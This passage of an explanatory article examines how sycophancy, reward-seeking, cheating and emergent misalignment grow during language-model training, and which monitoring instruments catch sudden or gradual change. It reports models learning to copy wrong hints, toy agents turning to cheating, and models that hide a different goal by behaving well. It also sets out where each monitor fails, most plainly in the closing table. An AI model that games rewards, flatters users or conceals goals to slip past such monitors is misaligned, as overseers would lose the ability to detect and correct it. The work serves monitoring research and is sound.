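The covariance, or selection term, is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability, whether the trait earned the reward or merely tended to appear in answers that did. The second term, transmission, measures changes in the same answer's score. A sycophantic sentence remains sycophantic whichever checkpoint wrote it, so transmission is zero for traits of the text. It can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because a later checkpoint may represent the same sentence differently.

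The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds however fast the change is. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic and score 1, while the others score 0. If a step multiplies the probability of the sycophantic answers by 1.9 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.09, and the share of sycophantic answers rises from 10% to 19%. If the step multiplies them by 9 and 1/9 instead, the covariance is 0.8, and the share rises from 10% to 90%. In both cases, the covariance exactly equals the change in the share. The equation also holds at every step of the earlier log-odds example.

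Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely matched changes in real language models. In one experiment, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change from one step to the next. This confirms that they sampled enough answers to estimate the covariance well, but it isn't evidence that traits drift. They say the equation accounts for changes but can't forecast them, because calculating ω requires the probabilities from the next checkpoint.

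The individual terms do indicate the speed of change. A few steps would contribute most of the total covariance in a sudden transition, whereas gradual drift would spread the contributions over much of the run.

### Identical settings, different endings

One experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how differently a trait can develop in repeated runs. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. In all but one version of the experiment, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

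They measured sycophancy on 512 new questions with wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the hint recommended a different wrong one. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

They trained each version with three random seeds for 100 updates. One of the three models ended up following almost every wrong hint when hints were right half the time, and two of the three did at both 75% and 90% accuracy. All the models trained with less accurate hints or no hints ended up following almost no wrong ones. For the 75% version, averaging over seeds would give a sycophancy rate of about two-thirds, which describes none of the three models well.

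Doing the arithmetic would earn more reward than copying hints that are right 75% of the time, since a model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. But copying is easier to learn, and the update rule can then preserve it. The rule compares eight answers to the same question and makes no change if all eight earn the same reward. A model that always copies the hint gives the same letter eight times, so it learns nothing from the question, even when the hint is wrong.

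A toy model from Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, explains how such runs can separate in the first place. Suppose an agent uses a softmax to choose between actions A and B, which earn the same reward, and a third action that earns less. On average, the update changes the balance between A and B at the rate

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = advantage · (p_A − p_B)

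A and B earn the same reward, and their advantage is the amount by which that reward exceeds the current average. The advantage is positive as long as the agent sometimes takes the worse action, so whichever of A and B is more common gains on the other. If they start out exactly equally common, chance in the first few batches puts one ahead, and further training widens its lead. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this effect in Geodesic's simulations.

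This divergence can be slow because the advantage shrinks as the worse action becomes rare. A's lead over B keeps growing, but at a falling rate. So two runs that end far apart may have separated gradually, without a transition in either.

Geodesic also considers an agent that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, or cheat and always get the reward. If cheating is rare at first, the agent learns to do the tasks honestly and may seem to have finished learning. With enough further training, it shifts sharply toward cheating, which earns more reward. A developer who stopped training early would not see this shift. The hint-following models might likewise have switched to arithmetic after more than 100 updates, though the update rule would have made the switch slow.

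The same mathematics applies to motives that lead to the same actions in training. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives had indistinguishable training curves. They behaved differently only in new situations, depending on which motive had been more common at the start. These are toy models, and Geodesic says they don't prove that language models behave the same way. If language models do, the o3 results are harder to generalize from, because they describe only one training run, and another from the same starting point might have ended with much more or much less reward-seeking.

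### Traits that settle within a few steps

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed traits inside a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, and selected 15 of those features. Before training, five tended to be active in correct answers to math problems, five in wrong answers, and five showed no connection with correctness.

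During 20 steps of reinforcement learning on such problems, features linked to correct answers generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers became less active. These changes leveled off around steps 3 to 5, although the model kept solving more problems afterwards. A trait can apparently stop changing while training continues to improve the skill that developed alongside it.

However, the features' average activity changed only because the model wrote different text, not because the network reorganized internally. To keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the features' response to any given text stayed fixed. Formatting could account for much of the change. The prompt contained four solved problems followed by a new one, and a pretrained model tends to continue this pattern by inventing another problem.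 The scoring program used the last answer in the output, so it would usually have marked these continuations wrong. A model could learn to stop after its answer within a few training steps, long before it got much better at math.

Five steps are also a quarter of this short run, and a longer run with smaller steps might have spread the same change over hundreds of them.

### A boundary between setups is not a moment in training

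Theories of reward-seeking often predict a sharp boundary, which is easy to mistake for a sudden change during training. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has such a boundary. In it, a model either reasons about reward or doesn't in each training environment, and its skill at each approach is separate. The more often it uses an approach, the faster that skill improves. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to others, especially similar ones.

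With a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts out more successful and the ordinary approach doesn't catch up, or if its skill improves faster. Adding environments helps it further if reasoning about reward transfers well between them. In that case, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training when the number of environments exceeds a critical value. This value is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and plotting it against the initial frequency of reward-seeking gives roughly a straight line on log-log axes. If the slope were −½, for example, reward-seeking that started out 100 times rarer would need ten times as many environments to dominate.

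The model makes strong assumptions, such as that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help at all with doing the task while thinking about reward. One commenter also pointed out that the model leaves out the difficulty of learning a skill, which could favor a single general strategy over many local ones. *Physics of RL* proposes testing such assumptions on small language models and checking whether reward-seeking rises along an S-shaped curve during a training run.

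Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on language models. One prediction, which also compares ways of training, is that more varied training with the same total computing power favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

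A small change in setup can completely change the outcome even if both runs change gradually. Suppose that reward-seeking starts at 1% and that, with n environments, its log-odds change by 0.001 · (n − 50) per step. With 49 environments, it slowly dies out. With 51, it eventually takes over, but needs about 4,600 steps to reach 50%. With 150, it gets there in 46 steps. In this example, reward-seeking grows most slowly just above 50 environments, where removing two environments can be enough to make it die out instead.

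The hint experiment also has a boundary, somewhere between 25% and 50% hint accuracy. With four possible answers, copying hints that are right 25% of the time gets no more reward than guessing, so training shouldn't favor it. Above 25%, copying gets more reward than guessing for a model that can't yet do arithmetic. The final results show that raising hint accuracy past the boundary can produce a sycophantic model, but only checkpoints from within a run can show whether the sycophancy grew suddenly or gradually.

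## Which instruments catch jumps and which catch drift

To find out whether a trait such as sycophancy grew suddenly or gradually, developers need measurements from many checkpoints of the same run. They also need a rule for deciding which measurements call for action. A transition detector checks how fast a quantity is changing, while a reference comparison checks how far it has moved from its value at a fixed earlier checkpoint. Developers can apply either rule to almost any quantity, so whether they notice a gradual change depends largely on which rule they use.

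### One rise at two speeds

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test answers at the start of a training stage and in 90% of them 1,000 steps later. Its developers test it every 50 steps on 300 samples. One alarm sounds if the misbehavior rate rises by 20 percentage points between consecutive tests, and another sounds if it reaches 20 percentage points above the rate at the starting checkpoint.

If the rise is steady, misbehavior increases by 4 points per test. The standard error of the difference between two tests, with true rates p and q, is

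√( p(1 − p)/300 + q(1 − q)/300 )

The standard error of the difference is about 4 points when both rates are near 50%, so each increase is about as large as the sampling noise. Noise would have to add another 16 points, or nearly four standard errors, to set off the first alarm, so that alarm would stay silent in more than 999 of 1,000 such runs. The comparison with the starting checkpoint reaches 20 points at step 250, though noise could set off its alarm about one test earlier or later.

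If the whole rise happens within 50 steps, both alarms go off. Even if a test falls in the middle of the rise, at least one of the intervals on either side contains 40 points of it.

If the developers lowered the first threshold to 8 points, noise would probably set off the alarm at some point during the steady rise. But it would also do so in about 40% of runs in which misbehavior stayed at 50% throughout. Larger samples would remove these false alarms without making the rule better at catching drift, because the true increase per test would still be only 4 points. More frequent tests would make drift even harder to catch, since the increase per test would be only 2 points if the developers tested every 25 steps.

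### How transition detectors work

An LLC curve tracks the complexity of a network's solution. To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, a program starts from the saved weights and takes thousands of noisy gradient steps, with a pull toward the starting point that keeps it nearby. Hoogland and colleagues then calculate

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss at the nearby settings − loss at the checkpoint)

The constant nβ sets how strongly the loss limits how far the program moves. If nβ is 30 and the average loss nearby is 2 higher than at the checkpoint, the estimate is 30 × 2 = 60. A solution that needs precise weights gets a high estimate because most nearby settings have much higher loss.

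To divide training into stages, Hoogland and colleagues lightly smooth the LLC curve and look for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. A steady rise has no plateaus, so it would count as one long stage. The logarithmic scale also affects what counts as a plateau. An LLC that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so the same drift could pass for a plateau early in training but not later.

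A new ability can change the LLC as easily as a new goal can. Two of the stages in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which had no goal in the relevant sense, came from a circuit for predicting repeated text. They point out that someone still has to interpret any change the curve shows.

The curve can also move because of how researchers estimate it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that estimates for a single trained model varied systematically with how strongly the sampler was pulled toward its starting point. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampling method can give plausible but inaccurate results without obvious warning. A variant that adapts the step size for each parameter fails more visibly, returning invalid numbers when the steps are too large. Researchers therefore need to use the same settings for every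 checkpoint and verify that the sampler worked at each one.

A gradient-norm detector takes much less computation, because training already computes the gradient at every step. The program records the gradient's length and looks for a peak, which can mark a real transition. In the earlier example of a planner built from two components, a and b, the gradient norm peaks when the product ab reaches one third, in the middle of the rapid rise (if the components start out equal). A skill that depends on only one component produces no peak, since its gradient shrinks from the start, and neither does a slow change under a small, constant gradient. A peak can also come from a batch of unusual examples or a switch to new data, as it did in the experiments with risky and sound financial advice.

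Change-point tests use the model's outputs. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that physicists use to find phase transitions without knowing in advance which quantity to watch. For each point between two checkpoints, the method puts outputs from the last few checkpoints before it in one pool and outputs from the first few after it in another. It then estimates how well an ideal classifier could tell which pool a text came from. The score is 0 if the pools are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier is always right, and a peak marks a possible transition.

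For a behavior that is either present or absent in each answer, the score works out as

(p − q)² / (4m(1 − m))

where p and q are the rates of the behavior in the two pools and m is their average. A jump from 10% to 90% scores 0.64. The steady rise in the example scores only 0.0016 near its midpoint if each pool contains one checkpoint. Pools of five checkpoints raise that to 0.04. The square in the formula also means that saving checkpoints twice as often cuts the score for steady drift to a quarter, while a jump between two checkpoints scores the same as before.

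Arnold and colleagues found that transitions occurred at different times in training depending on the prompt. Some appeared across many prompts and coincided with rapid changes in the weights. Their test needs no list of bad behaviors, so it could reveal a change that nobody had thought to look for. However, it can also pick up trivial differences. When they gave models a bare number as the prompt, the outputs of every Pythia model they tried changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. During training, the test could similarly detect a transition when a model merely learns to stop after its answer.

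*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses a narrower test, which counts the correct words a model produces and tracks the variance of that count divided by its average. This ratio equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. At the transition, the ratio came close to 1 and a separate measure of distance from a Poisson distribution peaked. Agreement between the two statistics makes a false alarm less likely, but both measure the ability to write words, so neither is likely to respond to a change in the model's goals.

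### Measuring from a fixed point

Developers can turn a change-point test into a reference comparison by always using the starting checkpoint's outputs as the first pool. They can likewise compare the LLC with its starting value. In the mouse experiment, the LLC fell slowly during the cheese phase while the policy stayed the same. A detector for steep changes would miss that decline, but a comparison with the start of the phase would reveal it.

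The reference can also be a known policy instead of a checkpoint, as when Elliott and colleagues sorted the mouse's training into phases. A slow approach to a policy then counts the same as a sudden one. This works only for policies the researchers have thought of. For example, a mouse that had learned to patrol the edge of the grid might have been far from all of them, and the program would then have left it unclassified.

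The main difficulty with a reference comparison is that post-training is meant to change a model. Control runs, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's with secure code, help separate wanted from unwanted changes. The reference also has to stay fixed. If developers approve a 15-point rise in each of three stages and reset the reference after each one, a 20-point threshold will miss the total rise of 45 points.

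A cumulative-sum test, long a standard tool in factory quality control, can catch changes too small to cross such a threshold. It adds up the excess over the starting rate from one test to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − x_0 − k)

Here x_t is the rate at test t, x_0 is the starting rate and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The alarm sounds when the sum S_t exceeds a limit. Suppose k is 4 points and the limit is 20. The steady rise adds 0, 4, 8 and 12 points at the first four tests, so without noise the alarm sounds at step 200, one test before the simple comparison. The sum is more useful if misbehavior rises by only 10 points and stays there. The first two alarms would never sound, but the sum would grow by 6 points per test and pass the limit at the fourth test after the rise.

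A cumulative sum also accumulates any error in the starting rate. If the developers underestimated that rate by 5 points, the sum would grow by 1 point per test even in a stable model and trigger a false alarm at the 21st test. They should therefore test the starting checkpoint on many more samples than the later ones.

### Tracking a direction inside the model

Researchers can also follow a trait inside the network. They record the network's internal activity when it is told to show the trait and when it is told to do the opposite, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. Chen and colleagues (2025, a different team from those behind the BERT and polygon experiments) called such directions for character traits "persona vectors" and used them to monitor, predict and reduce character changes during fine-tuning. According to the textbook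 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract such a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

Developers can use the same vector to prevent a change. If they add it to the model's activity during fine-tuning, the model can fit the data without moving in that direction. But they should then check the result with another instrument, because they have suppressed the movement they were monitoring.

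Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a monitor that combines seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. (Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction.) They extracted each direction once, before fine-tuning, from 150 examples with the trait and 150 without it. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged its internal activity, h. For a trait with direction d, the drift at checkpoint k is

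(h_k · d) − (h_0 · d)

where the dot measures how far the activity extends along the direction. This compares each checkpoint with the original model, so it doesn't matter whether the change was sudden.

Much of the drift lay along a single axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. Moving along this axis meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But distance along it was not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two Llama runs moved equally far, but one model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. In Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless math problems moved them in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far.

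The full monitor therefore uses all seven drifts to predict how often a model will give misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on four datasets and tested it on three others, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6%.

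This is the best direct evidence that developers can catch misalignment without waiting for a jump, but the test was fairly favorable. The monitor had already learned from bad medical advice and insecure code, and the two new datasets that made models misaligned contained risky financial advice and subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice. A new goal unrelated to bad advice might produce a quite different pattern. Nghiem and colleagues also say the monitor may need recalibration for a new kind of model, a longer run or a model that starts out misaligned. When they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, the size of the drift reached its maximum by step 10, so it no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

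A fixed direction can also stop matching the trait. If training turns the network's representation of honesty by 60 degrees, a movement along the new direction looks only half as large when measured along the old one, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. After a turn of 90 degrees, it doesn't show up at all. Extracting the direction again at each checkpoint would avoid this, but the measuring scale would then change along with the model. Developers could measure along both the old and new directions and treat a growing angle between them as a warning in itself.

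Another method is to measure the direction in which the weights change during training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Fierro and Roger (2025), who detected emergent misalignment from how closely that change matched a known misalignment direction. The evidence covers only models with 7 billion parameters. The method also requires a known direction, and one direction may not work for every kind of training data. Li and colleagues found that, in internal activity, the direction produced by bad medical advice can be unrelated to the one produced by insecure code.

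### Testing what a checkpoint pursues

These measurements are all indirect. The most direct instrument is a test in which the candidate goals lead to different choices, such as moving the coin in CoinRun or the belief tests on o3. Developers can repeat such a test at each checkpoint, record the share of choices that favor each goal, and apply a reference comparison or a cumulative sum to those shares.

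The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the original study of emergent misalignment, models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for interesting behavior, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A developer who changed questions halfway through a run could therefore create a large jump in the results or hide one. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this by using the same sentence openings for every checkpoint.

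The judge model should also stay the same. On 100 completions from one study, two different judge models agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), but when one of them scored the same completions again, it gave identical scores 94% of the time.

A model can pass neutral tests even after it has changed. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training two large models before misalignment became significant, then tested them with adversarial prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the copy trained on secure code, so stopping early seems to have worked. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version, so the neutral tests had apparently missed a change that was already present.

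### The case for watching only for jumps

The best argument for transition detectors comes from johnswentworth, in a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the 2023 proposal to study training through its phase transitions. Between transitions, change is slow and continuous, so observers can see where the model is heading and have time to respond. Such forecasts fail at a transition, so developers should concentrate on detecting transitions, even if most change happens between them.

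This is a good reason to want some warning of jumps, but it depends on someone already measuring the right quantity during the slow periods. In the worked example, anyone who plotted the 21 test results would notice the steady rise, but if no test separated the two goals, there would be nothing to plot. The argument also depends on people looking at the plot and acting on it, and an automated training run would therefore need an alarm for gradual change as well as one for jumps.

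Forecasts can also fail when change is slow. Suppose a behavior rises from 2% to 4% between two tests. Someone who expects it to keep rising 2 points per test will predict that it reaches 50% after 23 more tests. If constant selection is driving the rise, it will take between four and five more tests.

The argument also assumes that behavior reveals the goal. This is reasonable for a CoinRun agent if researchers choose suitable levels. It is much less safe for a model that behaves well in order to protect a different goal, because an outside observer couldn't see the drift that Grace describes and so would have nothing to extrapolate from. This is one reason to track internal directions as well. Nghiem and colleagues chose to measure activity partly because it should depend less on how a model behaves during evaluation.

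Advance warning also matters less during training than it would after release, because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. If an alarm goes off because behavior jumped between steps 500 and 550, they can restart from step 500 with different data. After a gradual change, they have to choose among checkpoints that all have some of the unwanted behavior, and the longer they take to notice, the more training they have to discard. So jumps aren't obviously more dangerous than gradual changes during training.

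A transition may also have a gradual precursor. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the attention heads that later formed the circuit for repeated text began to work together one or two stages earlier, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, said in a comment that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that the learning coefficient seems to show transitions earlier, while they are still under way. But he was unsure whether it would do so early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

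### Four ways the proposal could fail

The proposal lists four ways its approach could fail. One is that transitions could be too rare, with most important structures forming gradually. Timaeus, the research organization that the proposal's authors founded, calls uncertainty about how common transitions are the strongest critique it knows. It replies that simple measurements may miss transitions, so researchers should start with small systems where they can definitely show that transitions occur. Starting with small systems is sensible, but the possibility of hidden transitions makes the idea harder to refute, since someone can always blame a failed search on the instrument. In the follow-up, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the team says that finding stages in more realistic transformers made it substantially more confident. Those transformers were still tiny, with 3 million parameters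 or fewer, and their stages provide little evidence about goals.

Transitions could also be so frequent that some part of the network is always going through one, which would make an alarm for each useless. In a small example from Michaud and colleagues, a network had a separate sudden drop in loss for each of its 500 subtasks. Hoogland and colleagues expect that only large changes, such as gaining the ability to learn from examples in the input, will produce separate plateaus in the LLC curve. That would mean fewer alarms, but the curve would reveal a change of goal only if that change was also large. Swapping "get the coin" for "go right" might require very little change in a network that already represented both.

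A third danger is that each transition changes so much of the network that researchers have to interpret it all again. The authors have more evidence against this danger than against the others. They cite Li and colleagues (2021), who found that models can perform very well even when training can move the weights in only a few directions, and Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018), who found that networks sorting inputs into k categories tend to learn within about k slowly changing directions. These results are encouraging, but moving along a single direction can slightly change every weight in the network, so a change along few directions may still be hard to trace to a particular part. Measuring a separate LLC for each attention head addresses this more directly by showing which heads are changing.

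Finally, the structures could be so isolated that understanding each one doesn't add up to understanding the model. The paper's answer is mostly a hope that future methods will show where circuits form, how they connect and what they do. This may be the most serious of the four problems for catching a change of goal, because a complete list of new circuits wouldn't show a developer which of them the model uses to choose between a coin and a wall.

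Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the proposal favorably but questioned whether transitions should be its central subject. She thought singular learning theory might explain how networks generalize whether or not they go through transitions, and that this deserved more emphasis. That emphasis would suit the problem of learned goals, since how the final goal applies in new situations matters most.

### What frequent checks cost

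Frequent checkpoints take up space. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the 21 checkpoints in the worked example would fill about 300 gigabytes. For a model with 671 billion parameters, they would fill about 28 terabytes. Developers who train only a small adapter can save just the adapter, which is far smaller.

Computing time is often the tighter limit. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports that estimating the LLC took about an hour per run of a small transformer on a TPU, a chip for training neural networks. The estimate at each checkpoint used eight separate samplers with 4,000 steps each, for a total of 32,000 steps. That is about 70 times as many as in the 450-step reinforcement learning stage described earlier. For a large model, a developer would have to use far fewer steps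 and accept a noisier estimate.

Change-point tests also need many samples. Arnold and colleagues generated 10,280 short texts for each setting in one experiment. The belief tests on o3 required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, so applying them to all 21 checkpoints would take 756 copies. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint and no generated answers, though calibrating it requires behavioral tests of earlier runs.

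It therefore makes sense to use the instruments that need few resources often and the others selectively. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using their monitor to decide when to run behavioral tests. If behavior differs between the first and last checkpoints, developers can also search for the change by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This finds the relevant 50-step interval among 20 in about five tests, provided the behavior moved in only one direction. Developers still need some tests at fixed times, because tests run only when the monitor flags a change won't catch the changes it misses.

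| Instrument | Change it catches | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLC curve, searched for plateaus and steep rises | Large shifts in the complexity of a solution, including new abilities | Steady drift, and a switch between equally complex goals |
| Gradient-norm peak | A short period in which the loss pushes hard on the weights | Slow change, and changes of goal that don't affect the loss |
| Change-point test on outputs | A sudden change in what the model writes, even one that nobody predicted | Drift that is small between neighboring checkpoints, and changes that the prompts don't bring out |
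| Comparison with a fixed checkpoint | Fast or slow change, once the total is large enough | Small lasting changes below the threshold, and changes in anything it doesn't measure |
| Cumulative-sum test | Small changes that persist, as well as large ones | Changes smaller than the allowance, and brief changes that reverse |
| Fixed internal direction | Fast or slow movement along a known trait, sometimes before behavior changes much | Goals unrelated to the chosen traits, and traits whose internal direction has rotated |
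| Repeated tests of what the model pursues | Fast or slow change in choices between known candidate goals | Goals that nobody thought to test, and goals that the model hides |
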